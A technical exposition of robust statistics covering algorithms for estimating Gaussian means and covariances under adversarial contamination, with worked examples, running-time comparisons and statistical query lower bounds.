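An estimator can be robust to both outliers and heavy tails. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) treats the two problems jointly. Dong and colleagues describe a concurrent nearly-linear-time algorithm with a stronger confidence guarantee, but it relies on semidefinite solvers that were not yet practical.

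### Choosing an algorithm

For Gaussian data with known covariance, the filter is a sensible default because it is slow only when the outliers are spread over many directions. Quantum entropy scoring is the better choice when such outliers are likely or when d is very large. Dimension halving is useful when ε and the common variance are unknown. The table leaves out constants, sampling noise and logarithmic factors in the running time.

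| Method | Contamination | Error | Time | Must be known | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Strong | ε√log(1/ε) | nd² at worst | Covariance, ε | Yes |
| Convex programming | Strong | ε√log(1/ε) | Polynomial, impractical | Covariance, ε | None with the paper |
| Gradient descent | Strong | ε√log(1/ε) | Polynomial, loose bound | Covariance, ε | None with the paper |
| Dimension halving | Huber | ε√log d | nd² + d³ | That all variances are equal | Yes |
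| Guess and semidefinite program | Strong | ε√log(1/ε) | nd/ε⁶ | Covariance, ε | None with the paper |
| Quantum entropy scoring | Strong | ε√log(1/ε) | nd | Covariance, ε | Scoring only |
| Median of means, by coordinate | Heavy tails, few outliers | Grows like √d | nd | Number of groups | Easy to write |
| Lee–Valiant, with Euclidean distance | Heavy tails | Grows like √d with planted outliers | nd | Failure probability | Easy to write |

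## Estimating the covariance, then the whole Gaussian

The mean estimators above need the covariance, or at least its shape. But the covariance measures spread around the mean, so when both are unknown it isn't obvious which to estimate first. Subtracting data points from each other makes it possible to estimate the covariance first, because the difference between two inliers has mean zero whatever μ is.

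### The full procedure

Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the procedure in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions*. It takes n points from N(μ, Σ), of which an adversary has replaced a fraction ε:

1. Split the points into n/2 pairs, and turn each pair (X, Y) into the single point (X − Y)/√2.
2. Estimate the covariance of these new points, using the fact that their mean is zero. Call the estimate Σ̂.
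3. Whiten the original points by multiplying each one by Σ̂^(−1/2).
4. Estimate the mean of the whitened points with an algorithm for identity covariance, such as the filter. Call the estimate ν.
5. Return the Gaussian with mean Σ̂^(1/2)ν and covariance Σ̂.

Dividing by √2 gives covariance Σ, since X − Y has covariance 2Σ. Each outlier corrupts only its own pair, so εn outliers corrupt at most εn of the n/2 pairs, and the corrupted fraction at most doubles. Pairing the points at random barely helps, since a fraction of about 2ε − ε² of the pairs would still contain an outlier. The doubling mainly affects how much corruption an estimator can tolerate. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (2026) uses the same trick when the mean is unknown, and a bound that holds for ε below 1/32 with a known mean then holds only for ε below 1/64.

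The estimate Σ̂ from Step 2 has relative Frobenius error O(ε log(1/ε)), as explained below. This error bounds the total variation distance up to a constant factor, so N(μ, Σ̂) is within O(ε log(1/ε)) of N(μ, Σ) in total variation.

Step 4 needs more care because whitening with an estimated covariance only brings the inliers' covariance close to the identity. The original analysis treats this mismatch as corruption of a further fraction η = O(ε log(1/ε)) of the points. The mean filter's error at a corrupted fraction η is of order η√log(1/η), which is O(ε log^(3/2)(1/ε)).

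This argument is wasteful. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues whiten a fresh batch of points and use a mean estimator that tolerates a covariance slightly different from the identity. The variance certificate from the mean filter explains why this works. An error of order ε log(1/ε) in Σ̂ changes the inliers' variance along any direction by at most about that much, and the filter already tolerates this much excess variance when it stops. The error in the mean therefore stays at

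O(√(ε · ε log(1/ε))) = O(ε√log(1/ε)).

Step 5 multiplies everything by Σ̂^(1/2), which leaves total variation distance unchanged. The errors from the mean and the covariance add up to O(ε log(1/ε)), mostly from the covariance. At ε = 0.01, this improves on the original bound by a factor of about 2.1. The 2019 version of *Robust Estimators* still states the weaker bound, but Li and Ye (2020), in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time*, state the stronger one for an arbitrary Gaussian.

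### Why the covariance requires fourth moments

For data with mean zero, Σ is the expected value of XXᵀ, so estimating the covariance is a mean estimation problem in which each data point is a list of the d² products XᵢXⱼ. A filter for this mean has to check the variance of these products, which involves products of four coordinates.

A direction in this larger space corresponds to a symmetric d-by-d matrix M with ‖M‖_F = 1, and the position of a point x along it is xᵀMx. Suppose for now that we could whiten the data with the true covariance. The variance of xᵀMx for a standard Gaussian is 2‖M‖_F², so the quadratic polynomial

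p(x) = (xᵀMx − tr M)/√2

has mean 0 and variance 1 on the inliers. (The trace, tr M, is the sum of M's diagonal entries.) With M = uuᵀ for a unit vector u, the polynomial depends only on the squared coordinate of x along u. With M = I/√d, it becomes (|x|² − d)/√(2d), which depends only on the length of x.

These polynomials fit the way we measure covariance error. If an estimate Σ̂ is the average of XXᵀ over some set of points, its relative Frobenius error s is √2 times the largest shift in the average of any p. So some polynomial has an average that is off by s/√2. If a fraction ε of outliers causes the shift, they add about

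ε · (s/(√2·ε))² = s²/(2ε)

to the variance of that polynomial. This is the mean filter's certificate again, with quadratic polynomials in place of directions.

The error is larger than for the mean because a quadratic polynomial of a Gaussian has heavier tails than a single coordinate. The most extreme ε fraction of inliers can lie at a distance of order log(1/ε) instead of √log(1/ε). Outliers at that distance look like inliers, but they can shift the average by about ε log(1/ε) while adding only about ε log²(1/ε) to the variance.

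### Filtering without knowing the true covariance

In the mean problem, we knew that the inliers had variance 1 in every direction. Here the variance of a quadratic polynomial on the inliers depends on Σ, which is what we want to find. The filter in *Robust Estimators* uses the current sample covariance instead, and relies on the fact that the covariance of a Gaussian determines all its fourth moments. It takes data with mean zero, ε and an acceptable failure probability τ, and works as follows:

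1. Compute Σ′, the average of xxᵀ over the current points, and whiten each point to get y = Σ′^(−1/2)x.
2. Delete any point for which |y|² is more than a constant times d log(n/τ). If there were any, go back to step 1.
3. List the d² products of each y's coordinates as a vector z. Average zzᵀ over the points and subtract the part that a mean of exactly I contributes. The top eigenvector, reshaped into a d-by-d matrix M, gives the polynomial p with the largest variance.
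4. If that variance is at most 1 + C·ε·log²(1/ε), stop and return Σ′.
5. Otherwise compute the median of p over the points. Find a T of at least 10 log(1/ε) for which at least a share 3ε/(T² log² T) of the points have values T + 3 or more away from the median.
6. Delete the points whose values are at least T from the median, and go back to step 1.

The filter still works when it compares the data with the wrong Gaussian, whose covariance is Σ′ instead of Σ. The outliers can only add to the average of xxᵀ, and the average over the surviving inliers is close to Σ, so Σ′ can't be much smaller than Σ in any direction. If Σ′ is off by s in relative Frobenius distance, the variance the filter predicts from Σ′ is off by order s + s². But the outliers that cause an error of s raise the variance of some polynomial by order s²/ε. Once s is a large enough multiple of ε, this increase exceeds the error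 in the predicted variance, so the filter can detect it.

With d²/ε² samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the filter reaches a relative Frobenius error of O(ε log(1/ε)) under strong contamination. As in the mean filter, each round deletes more outliers than inliers, so the process ends.

The matrix in step 3 has d² rows and d² columns. In 100 dimensions, that is 100 million entries, or 800 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran the experiments for *Being Robust* on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, which limited their covariance tests to 100 dimensions, compared with 400 for the mean.

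*Robust Estimators* also contains a convex-programming version with the same error. It searches for weights that make the weighted covariance close to Σ, using a separation oracle with two tests. One looks for a polynomial with tr M = 0 whose variance is too large. The other checks whether the squared lengths of any group of at most εn points deviate too far from d in total. The algorithm runs the search once to get a rough covariance, uses it to discard very distant points, and then runs the search again.

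### An example in 100 dimensions

Suppose d = 100, the true covariance is I, and 5% of the points are outliers at the origin. We know that the true mean is 0, so pairing is unnecessary, and the sample is large enough to ignore sampling noise.

The sample covariance is 0.95·I. The variance in each direction is off by 0.05, but the relative Frobenius error is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and the fitted Gaussian is about 0.14 from the true one in total variation. A filter that looks for directions of excess variance would find none, because the variance is 0.95 in every direction.

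The outliers' lengths give them away. A typical inlier has a squared length between 70 and 130, while the outliers have length zero. The polynomial (|x|² − 100)/√200 is therefore about −7.1 at every outlier, and its variance over all the points is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 7.07² − 0.35² ≈ 3.3,

where −0.35 is its average. On clean data the variance would be 1. The filter first whitens with 0.95·I, which raises the figure to 3.7. Every polynomial with tr M = 0 has a variance of only 1.05, so the top eigenvector points to the squared length. If the filter then deletes the points that are more than 5 from the median, all the outliers go, along with about one inlier in 24,000.

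If the mean were unknown, pairing would make these outliers harder to find. About 9.5% of the pairs would combine an inlier with an outlier, giving X/√2, which has a squared length of around 50 instead of 0. The sample covariance would still be 0.95·I, but the variance of the polynomial would fall from 3.3 to 2.1.

The example uses a cutoff of 5, but the theorem uses 10 log(1/ε), which is 30 at ε = 0.05. With that cutoff, the filter could never delete outliers whose values are only about 7 from the median. The proof also needs a constant C so large that the filter would stop immediately and return 0.95·I. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows an error of some constant times ε log(1/ε) = 0.15, since a constant of 4 is enough to allow an error of 0.5. But the guarantee alone is very weak in an example like this one.

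Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios, so they tuned the cutoffs to the data. When they ran this example with 20,000 points, the error exceeded that of the sample covariance of the inliers by only about 0.0001, compared with at least 0.1 for the algorithm by Lai and colleagues. The total error was still large, because even 19,000 clean points in 100 dimensions give a relative Frobenius error of about 0.7.

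### Faster algorithms

The fourth-moment filter takes time of order n²d, or d⁵ for fixed ε, because n must grow like d². The dimension-halving algorithm by Lai and colleagues decomposes matrices with d² rows and columns, which took time of order d^4.74 with the matrix multiplication methods of 2019. Computing the ordinary sample covariance with those methods took time of order about d^3.26.

*Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that, for fixed ε, is nearly as fast as computing the sample covariance. Writing out the d² products for every point would take too long, but the algorithm needs only quantities such as xᵀMx, which fast matrix multiplication can compute for all the points together.

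The algorithm has two phases. It starts from a matrix that is at least as large as Σ in every direction and whitens the data with it. The whitened inliers then have variance at most 1 in every direction, so xᵀMx has variance at most 2 for every M with ‖M‖_F = 1. This lets a mean estimator for data with bounded covariance produce a tighter upper bound on Σ. The algorithm repeats these steps until the bound is close to Σ. The running time grows with log κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest.

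In the second phase, the current estimate is within some small τ of Σ in every direction. The variance of xᵀMx is then within 6τ of 2, so the algorithm has a nearly correct reference value and can use a more accurate mean estimator. By the variance certificate, an uncertainty of order τ in the reference adds an error of order √(ετ). Each round therefore shrinks the error from τ to about √(ετ), until it reaches ε log(1/ε). At ε = 0.001, leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 falls to 0.01 and then to 0.003, which is below ε log(1/ε) = 0.007.

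Each phase uses a semidefinite program solver whose running time grows quickly as ε shrinks. Li and Ye put the resulting factor at 1/ε⁸, or about 26 billion at ε = 0.05. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm would be faster than the filter at that ε only above roughly 30,000 dimensions. Li and Ye removed this factor in 2020 by using quantum entropy scoring in both phases. The second phase required a new analysis because the products of coordinates have heavier tails than a Gaussian and their covariance is only approximately known. Apart from logarithmic factors, including log κ, their algorithm takes no longer than computing the sample covariance.

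A further large speed-up would require a faster way to estimate the covariance of clean data, since clean data are a special case of the problem. Cheng and colleagues also ruled out the natural shortcut of compressing the n points into fewer random combinations before multiplying, because the accuracy required here needs almost n combinations. They also have a version whose running time doesn't depend on κ, but like the algorithm by Lai and colleagues, it bounds only the absolute error.

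### Inliers that are not Gaussian

The mean filter works for any inliers with known covariance and light tails. The covariance filter requires much more of the inliers, because it compares the data with the exact fourth moments of a Gaussian. Suppose the data are clean and 100-dimensional, with half of the points drawn from a Gaussian with covariance 0.8·I and half from one with covariance 1.2·I. Along any single direction, this mixture is hard to tell from a standard normal. But the squared lengths cluster around 80 and 120, and the polynomial (|x|² − 100)/√200 has a variance of 3.0, almost as much as in the corrupted example, even though these data contain no outliers.

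Several results weaken the Gaussian assumption. The table gives the error that efficient or nearly efficient algorithms can reach under strong contamination.

| Inliers | Error | Measured by | Samples and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε log(1/ε) | Relative Frobenius distance | Polynomial |
| Elliptical (shape only) | ε log(1/ε) | Relative Frobenius or spectral distance, depending on ε and d | Polynomial |
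| Satisfying a Poincaré inequality | Õ(ε) | Relative Frobenius distance | Quasi-polynomial |
| Sub-Gaussian | Õ(ε) | Relative spectral distance | Quasi-polynomial |
| Log-concave | ε^(1−γ) for any fixed γ > 0 | Relative spectral distance | Polynomial, with a power that grows as γ shrinks |

A distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality if the variance of any smooth function is at most a constant times the function's average squared gradient. It is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant. Quasi-polynomial means that the exponent of d grows slowly as ε shrinks. The relative spectral distance measures only the error in the worst direction, so the relative Frobenius distance can be up to √d times larger.

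#### Elliptical distributions

A point from an elliptical distribution has the form μ + ξAU, where U is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere, A is a fixed matrix, and ξ is a random positive number independent of U. The family includes the Gaussian, the multivariate Laplace and Student's t distributions, and the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or variance. The scatter matrix Σ = AAᵀ describes the shape of the distribution. It is defined only up to a constant factor and is proportional to the covariance if there is one.

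Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, gives a polynomial-time estimator for the scatter matrix. It takes differences between pairs of points to remove μ, then rescales each difference to length √d. The rescaling cancels the random factor ξ, so the rescaled differences have the same distribution as rescaled data from a Gaussian with scatter matrix Σ. In the two-scale example, rescaling would remove the variation in length. It would also make most of the outliers harmless in the paired version of the earlier example, since X/√2 and X have the same direction.

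But rescaling slightly distorts the eigenvalues. If the variance isn't concentrated in a few directions, the relative distortion is about 1/d in each direction and 1/√d in Frobenius distance. Novikov's method does not correct for this, so the corrupted fraction ε has to be large enough for the error bound to cover the distortion. The guarantee in relative spectral distance requires ε to be at least C log(d)/d, and the one in relative Frobenius distance requires at least C log(d)/√d. Even if C were 1, an ε of 5% would require about 90 dimensions for the spectral guarantee and about 46,000 for the Frobenius guarantee. The theorem also requires on the order of d² log⁵(d)/ε² samples and a Σ whose trace is at least C log d times its largest eigenvalue.

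The fourth moments of the rescaled points still depend on the unknown Σ, so Novikov estimates Σ in three stages, using new points for each. The first estimate, based only on an upper bound for the fourth moments, has a relative spectral error of order √ε. After whitening with this estimate, a filter checks only polynomials of the form (u·x)², whose variance hardly depends on the remaining error in the estimate. This reduces the relative spectral error to O(ε log(1/ε)). The data are then close enough to spherical for a final filter to check all quadratic polynomials against the known fourth moments of rescaled spherical data.

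Finding the worst u in the middle stage is computationally hard, so Novikov replaces the search with a sum-of-squares relaxation. The relaxation allows more candidates than the original problem, but semidefinite programming can solve it. The extra candidates still satisfy the inequalities used in the filter's proof, so the filter still works.

The scatter matrix is enough to find principal components, but the covariance also requires the overall scale. This can be estimated from the average squared length of the inliers, which is a one-dimensional problem. If quadratic polynomials of the inliers concentrate as tightly as they do for a Gaussian, which holds for a uniform distribution on an ellipsoid, the covariance estimate has the same relative Frobenius guarantee as before. For elliptical distributions with heavier, exponential tails, such as the multivariate Laplace, Novikov proves the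 bound in relative spectral distance.

#### Log-concave distributions

A log-concave distribution has density e^(−V(x)) for some convex function V, and it doesn't have to be symmetric. Examples include exponential distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex body. Letwin proved in 2026 that, in whitened coordinates, the variance of xᵀMx is at most 8‖M‖_F². For a Gaussian, the variance is exactly 2‖M‖_F². As in mean estimation, having only an upper bound reduces accuracy, and algorithms based on fourth moments alone only guarantee a covariance error of O(√ε).

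Higher moments can reduce the error, but an algorithm must be able to verify bounds on them. For a whitened log-concave distribution and an even number m, the mth moment along any direction is at most (Cm)^m for some constant C. Storozhenko (2026), in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions*, proves that the difference between the two sides of this bound is always a sum of squares of polynomials, so a semidefinite program can verify the bound by finding such a sum. The best earlier certificates for high moments became weaker as the dimension grew.

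The estimator uses these certificates to search for a possible clean dataset. The candidate must agree with the observed data on all but a fraction ε of the points and satisfy the moment bound. It then shares at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of its points with the true clean data, and the moment bound limits how much the remaining points can change the mean or the covariance. The resulting errors are

O(m² ε^(1−2/m)) for the covariance, in relative spectral distance, and

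O(m ε^(1−1/m)) for the mean, in whitened coordinates.

The covariance error is of order √ε with m = 4 and ε^0.9 with m = 20, but the factor m² offsets much of this gain at realistic values of ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the covariance bound falls from 0.51 at m = 4 to 0.36 at m = 8, then rises to 0.80 at m = 20. The estimator requires at least (md/ε)^(C₀m) samples for some constant C₀, and its running time is nd raised to a power that grows polynomially with m. For 100 coordinates, ε = 0.001 and m = 8, it requires about 10⁴⁷ samples even if C₀ is 1.

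## Making the error proportional to the corrupted fraction

The filters estimate a Gaussian's mean with error of order ε√log(1/ε) and its covariance with error of order ε log(1/ε), while the smallest achievable error is of order ε for both. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues remove the logarithmic factors for an adversary who can see the inliers and add outliers but can't remove inliers. Their algorithm for the mean runs in polynomial time, but the one for the covariance is far slower. Evidence suggests that no efficient algorithm can achieve O(ε) error if the adversary can also remove inliers.

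### Filtering along many directions

The ordinary filter checks one direction at a time, so it can't distinguish an outlier from an inlier that is fairly far out along that direction. Checking many perpendicular directions together makes it possible to tell them apart.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the measured variance is 1.01 in each of 50 perpendicular directions. If the inliers have variance 1, the outliers must have an average squared distance of 2 from the centre along each direction, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.4 standard deviations. Roughly one inlier in six is at least that far out along any given direction, so no single direction is enough to identify the outliers. But over all 50 directions, an outlier's squared distances add up to 100 on average. For an inlier the sum averages 50, and only about one inlier in 29,000 exceeds 100.

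The algorithm first runs the ordinary filter to get a rough estimate of the mean. It then repeats these steps, where C is a constant and β is a number that the user chooses:

1. Compute the sample covariance, and let V be the space spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 1 + ε/β.
2. If V has fewer than Cβ log(1/ε) dimensions, stop. Estimate the mean within V by exhaustive search, use the sample mean in all perpendicular directions, and return the two parts together.
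3. Otherwise, pick Cβ log(1/ε) of the dimensions of V and estimate the mean within them by exhaustive search.
4. Give each point a score equal to its squared distance from that estimate, measured only within these dimensions, minus the number of dimensions.
5. Find a cutoff that far more points exceed than a Gaussian would produce. Delete those points and go back to step 1.

When the algorithm stops, the variance is at most 1 + ε/β in every direction outside V. The variance certificate √(ελ), with λ = ε/β, then limits the error in those directions to about ε/√β, without a logarithmic factor. The adversary can still cause a larger error inside V, but V is small enough to search exhaustively.

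This filter must delete fewer inliers than the ordinary one, because deleting a fraction ε of them would do as much harm as an adversary removing them. The proof tracks the remaining outliers plus the missing inliers, as before, but gives each missing inlier an extra weight of about log(1/ε). This limits the total loss to about ε/log(1/ε) of the inliers, or 0.2% at ε = 0.01. The filter can easily stay within this limit because the scores of inliers have exponential tails, so doubling a distant cutoff roughly squares the small probability that an inlier exceeds it.

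### Exhaustive search and the factor √2

Within the small space V, the algorithm takes medians along a dense set of directions, as the brute-force algorithm for low dimensions does, but it combines them differently. Each median is within 1.25ε of the true mean along its direction, so the true mean lies in a slab 2.5ε wide. The intersection of all the slabs is a convex body that contains the true mean, and no two of its points are more than about 2.5ε apart. The algorithm searches a fine grid for the centre of the smallest ball that contains this body, and returns that centre.

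Jung proved in 1901 that every body of diameter D fits in a ball of radius D/√2, or about 0.71D. With D = 2.5ε, the error in V is therefore at most √π·ε, or about 1.77ε, which corresponds to ε/√2 in total variation. A radius of D/2 is not always enough, because the corners of an equilateral triangle with side D are D/√3, or 0.58D, from its centre. For a regular tetrahedron the distance is 0.61D, and in higher dimensions it approaches D/√2.

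Against this adversary, no estimator can guarantee an error below 1.25ε in distance, or about ε/2 in total variation, even with unlimited computing time. The algorithm's error can therefore come within a factor of √2 of this limit. The algorithm also improves on the Tukey median's bound of 2.5ε.

The theorem's total error is 1.77ε plus an error of ε/√β from outside V, so getting close to 1.77ε requires a large β. At ε = 0.01, the total is 0.023 for β = 4 and 0.020 for β = 25. But exhaustive search takes time exponential in the dimension of V, so the running time grows like a power of (1/ε)^β, where (1/ε)^β is 10⁸ for β = 4 and 10⁵⁰ for β = 25. Outliers placed to slip past the ordinary filter at this ε shift the mean by about 0.030, so the improvement over that filter is modest.

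The argument relies on the inliers having light tails and a median that accurately estimates the mean along every direction, so it extends beyond Gaussians to some symmetric distributions that are smooth near their centre. It can't extend to every light-tailed distribution, because no estimator can guarantee an error below order ε√log(1/ε) for that larger class, even in one dimension.

### An almost linear-time algorithm for the mean

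The 2017 theorem needs on the order of d⁶/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 400 coordinates and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples, although 40,000 are enough in principle. The goal was only to prove a polynomial bound, not to make it small.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, bring the requirement down to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm takes a parameter c between 0 and 1, has an error of O(ε/c), and runs in time

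nd + 1/ε^(2+c),

again up to logarithmic factors. With 400 coordinates, ε = 0.1 and 40,000 points, the first term is 16 million and the second is at most 1,000. The result holds for Huber contamination with identity covariance, and the same paper uses it to solve linear regression.

Like the ordinary filter, the older algorithm can take time of order nd² if an adversary spreads the outliers over many perpendicular directions. The new algorithm avoids this by picking directions at random, favouring those with high variance. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by Σ̂ − I, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance. This is power iteration stopped early, so the result is a random mixture of high-variance directions instead of the top eigenvector.

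The filter needs about log(d/ε) such directions, and they have to be nearly perpendicular. If a few eigenvectors dominate the covariance, repeated draws give almost the same vector each time. The algorithm therefore checks the angles between the draws:

- If the directions are nearly perpendicular, it filters along all of them together.
- If they are not, it sets one dominant eigenvector aside and continues in the space perpendicular to it.

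Either action substantially lowers the trace of a high power of Σ̂ − I, a quantity that depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. After a number of rounds polynomial in log(d/ε), the sample mean is accurate in every direction the algorithm has not set aside. It sets aside too many directions for exhaustive search, but few enough for the 2017 algorithm to handle quickly.

### Averages of quadratic polynomials

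Estimating a covariance amounts to estimating the averages of the quadratic polynomials p(x) = (xᵀMx − tr M)/√2. The exhaustive search used for the mean does not work with these polynomials in place of directions. It takes medians, which work for the mean only because a Gaussian is symmetric about it, and the values of p are not symmetric. For a single coordinate with variance 1, x² has an average of 1 but a median of about 0.45, so a median would be badly wrong even on clean data.

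Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the median with an estimator that improves on an existing rough estimate. They first run the ordinary covariance filter and whiten the data with the result, so that the remaining covariance Σ is within O(ε log(1/ε)) of the identity in Frobenius distance. Then they estimate the average of p in two parts:

1. Clip every value p(Xᵢ) to the range from −T to T, and average the clipped values.
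2. Simulate clean points from N(0, I), average the amounts by which their values of p fall outside the range, and add this to the first average.

With clipping, outliers can shift the first part by at most about 2Tε. The second part uses no real data, so outliers can't affect it. It has some error because the inliers come from N(0, Σ) rather than N(0, I), but the error is small because most of the difference between the two distributions of p lies near their centres, not in the tails.

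Suppose a coordinate has a true variance of 1.05 and the rough estimate is 1. The true average of p(x) = (x² − 1)/√2 is 0.035. With a cutoff of T = 3, the values beyond the cutoff contribute 0.034 under the true distribution and 0.028 under the simulated one, so the substitution causes an error of 0.006. At ε = 0.001, outliers can add about 0.003. The total error is at most about 0.009, a quarter of the 0.035 error in the rough estimate.

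In general, if T is of order log K for some constant K, the error is at most

‖Σ − I‖_F / K + O(ε log K).

Repeating the procedure with the improved estimate shrinks the first term until the error is O(ε). Ignoring constants, the rough estimate's error is too large by a factor of only log(1/ε). This factor is about 4.6 at ε = 0.01, so halving the error three times is enough.

### Finding the damaged polynomials

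The filter also needs a threshold for excess variance. For quadratic polynomials, this threshold depends on Σ, which is still uncertain by more than ε. Many polynomials can therefore seem to have excess variance even when there are no outliers to delete.

The algorithm first looks for ordinary directions whose variance exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), the uncertainty in Σ. If there are more than about log(1/ε) of them, it filters along them together, as it does when estimating the mean. Otherwise it sets aside the low-dimensional space V that they span.

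The algorithm searches the perpendicular space W for quadratic polynomials with excess variance. If it finds about log⁴(1/ε) of them that are uncorrelated under a standard Gaussian, it combines their squares into a single degree-four polynomial and deletes points where this polynomial is very large. If it finds fewer, it estimates their averages by exhaustive search with the clipping method. The sample covariance is accurate enough for all the other polynomials on W.

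### Joining two subspaces

The algorithm now has good estimates of the covariance within V and within W. In coordinates that separate these spaces, the full matrix is

Σ = [ Σ_V  Aᵀ ; A  Σ_W ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The block A describes how coordinates in V vary with coordinates in W, and neither estimate contains any information about it.

Estimating A reduces to estimating a mean. Among inliers whose V part equals a fixed vector v, the W part has mean approximately Av. No sample point will have exactly that V part, so the algorithm keeps each point x with probability exp(−‖x_V − v‖²/2), where x_V is its V part. The kept points average about v/2 in V and therefore about Av/2 in W. For example, if V and W are single coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.1, and v = 2, the kept points average 1 in V and 0.1 in W.

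The algorithm uses the robust O(ε) mean algorithm to estimate the W mean of the kept points. It repeats this for many random choices of v, then finds the matrix that minimises the average distance between predicted and estimated means. An adversary could concentrate the outliers around one v, so that they make up most of the kept points for that v. But the average corrupted fraction over the random choices is still O(ε), and because the fit minimises an average distance, a few bad estimates have a limited effect on it.

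For a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same pairing and whitening procedure as before. A spectral error of χ in the estimated covariance adds only O(χ) to the error in the mean, so the fitted Gaussian is within O(ε) of the true one in total variation. If ε is unknown, they run the algorithm for a series of guesses and compare the fitted Gaussians on the data, which increases the error by another constant factor.

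### The running time for the covariance

The number of samples is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the running time is polynomial in d and

(1/ε)^(O(log⁴(1/ε))).

Even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, this factor would be about 10²⁸ at ε = 0.1 and 10⁹⁰⁰ at ε = 0.01. Nobody could run the algorithm as analysed, so the result mainly shows that the dimension is not the obstacle to making the error proportional to ε.

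The extra running time comes from the degree-four polynomial, whose values on a Gaussian have heavier tails than the squared distances in the mean algorithm. The filter must therefore combine more polynomials before outliers stand out. Diakonikolas and colleagues calculate that even the most aggressive version of their filter needs on the order of log²(1/ε) polynomials, compared with log(1/ε) directions for the mean. Exhaustive search takes time exponential in this number, which is a fixed power of 1/ε for the mean but a power that grows as ε shrinks for the covariance. They conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm seems to require fundamentally new ideas.

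*Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) still describes the quasi-polynomial algorithm as the fastest known. According to that paper, no polynomial-time algorithm was known to reach an error of O(ε) even for the mean when the covariance is unknown. *Polynomial-Time Sum-of-Squares Can Robustly Estimate Mean and Covariance of Gaussians Optimally*, by Kothari, Manohar and Zhang, is consistent with this, because "optimally" in its title refers to an error of Õ(ε), which allows the logarithmic factors.

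The question may not stay open for long, and its status as of 2024 is worth rechecking. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of 372 AI-produced results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximations are hard to compute.

### Why removing inliers changes the problem

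An adversary who can replace points can shift the mean by order ε√log(1/ε) while keeping the covariance equal to the identity. If the adversary can only add points, the same constraint limits the shift to about ε. The inliers still contribute their full variance of 1, so the total variance stays at 1 only if the outliers' mean is within about 1 of the inliers' mean.

An algorithm could also check higher moments, such as the averages of products of three or four coordinates. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that an adversary can match these as well, up to an order that grows as ε shrinks.

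### Hiding a direction

Their construction begins with a distribution A on the real line. For any unit vector v, let P_v be the distribution in d dimensions that looks like A along v and like an independent standard normal in every perpendicular direction. They choose A to have two properties:

- A is within total variation ε of a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean δ, where δ is a large constant times ε.
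- The first m moments of A equal those of a standard normal.

The first property makes P_v a corrupted version of a Gaussian with mean δv. The second gives P_v the same moments up to order m as a clean Gaussian with mean 0. An estimator with error below δ/2 would have to return a point closer to δv than to 0, which would reveal information about v.

Diakonikolas and colleagues construct A by starting with the normal distribution centred at δ and adding a polynomial of degree m to its density over a central interval, chosen to correct the first m moments. The adversary removes inliers where the polynomial is negative and adds outliers where it is positive. They show that the total change can stay below ε with m as large as a constant times log^(1/4)(1/ε).

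The remaining difficulty is finding v. Moments up to order m contain no information about it, and there are about d^(m+1) moments of the next order. Trying random directions doesn't help either, since P_v is almost exactly normal along nearly all of them.

A general proof has to cover other strategies too. A statistical query algorithm submits a bounded function and receives its average over the distribution, accurate to within some tolerance. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. If two of these directions have a cosine of t, the correlation between their distributions P_v is about t^(m+1). In 400 dimensions, t is typically around 1/20, so with m = 3 the correlation is about six in a million. A query that helps detect one direction therefore gives almost no information about most of the others, and the algorithm needs either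 exponentially many queries or extremely precise answers.

For any constant c between 0 and ½, reaching an error of

O(ε · log^(½−c)(1/ε))

requires either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log^(c/2)(1/ε))). Simulating such precise answers from data takes a number of samples that is not polynomial in d and 1/ε together. The ordinary filter can itself run on statistical queries, because a covariance is a collection of averages. Its error of O(ε√log(1/ε)) is therefore essentially the best possible for polynomial-time algorithms of this kind. A similar construction, with a hidden direction in which the variance differs from 1, shows the same for the O(ε log(1/ε)) error in the covariance. That bound holds even if we only measure the error in the worst single direction.

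### What the lower bound proves

The theorem relies on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to statistical query algorithms. This class includes methods based on eigenvectors and moments, as well as many forms of local search. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that every known algorithm with a useful guarantee for this problem either belongs to the class or is easy to convert into one that does. An algorithm that uses individual data points in some other way could still do better. The standard example is finding a hidden subset of bits from examples that show whether the bits in it have an odd or even sum. Gaussian elimination solves this quickly from exact data, while statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries. But Gaussian elimination fails when some of the data are wrong, so it doesn't offer an obvious way to do better here.

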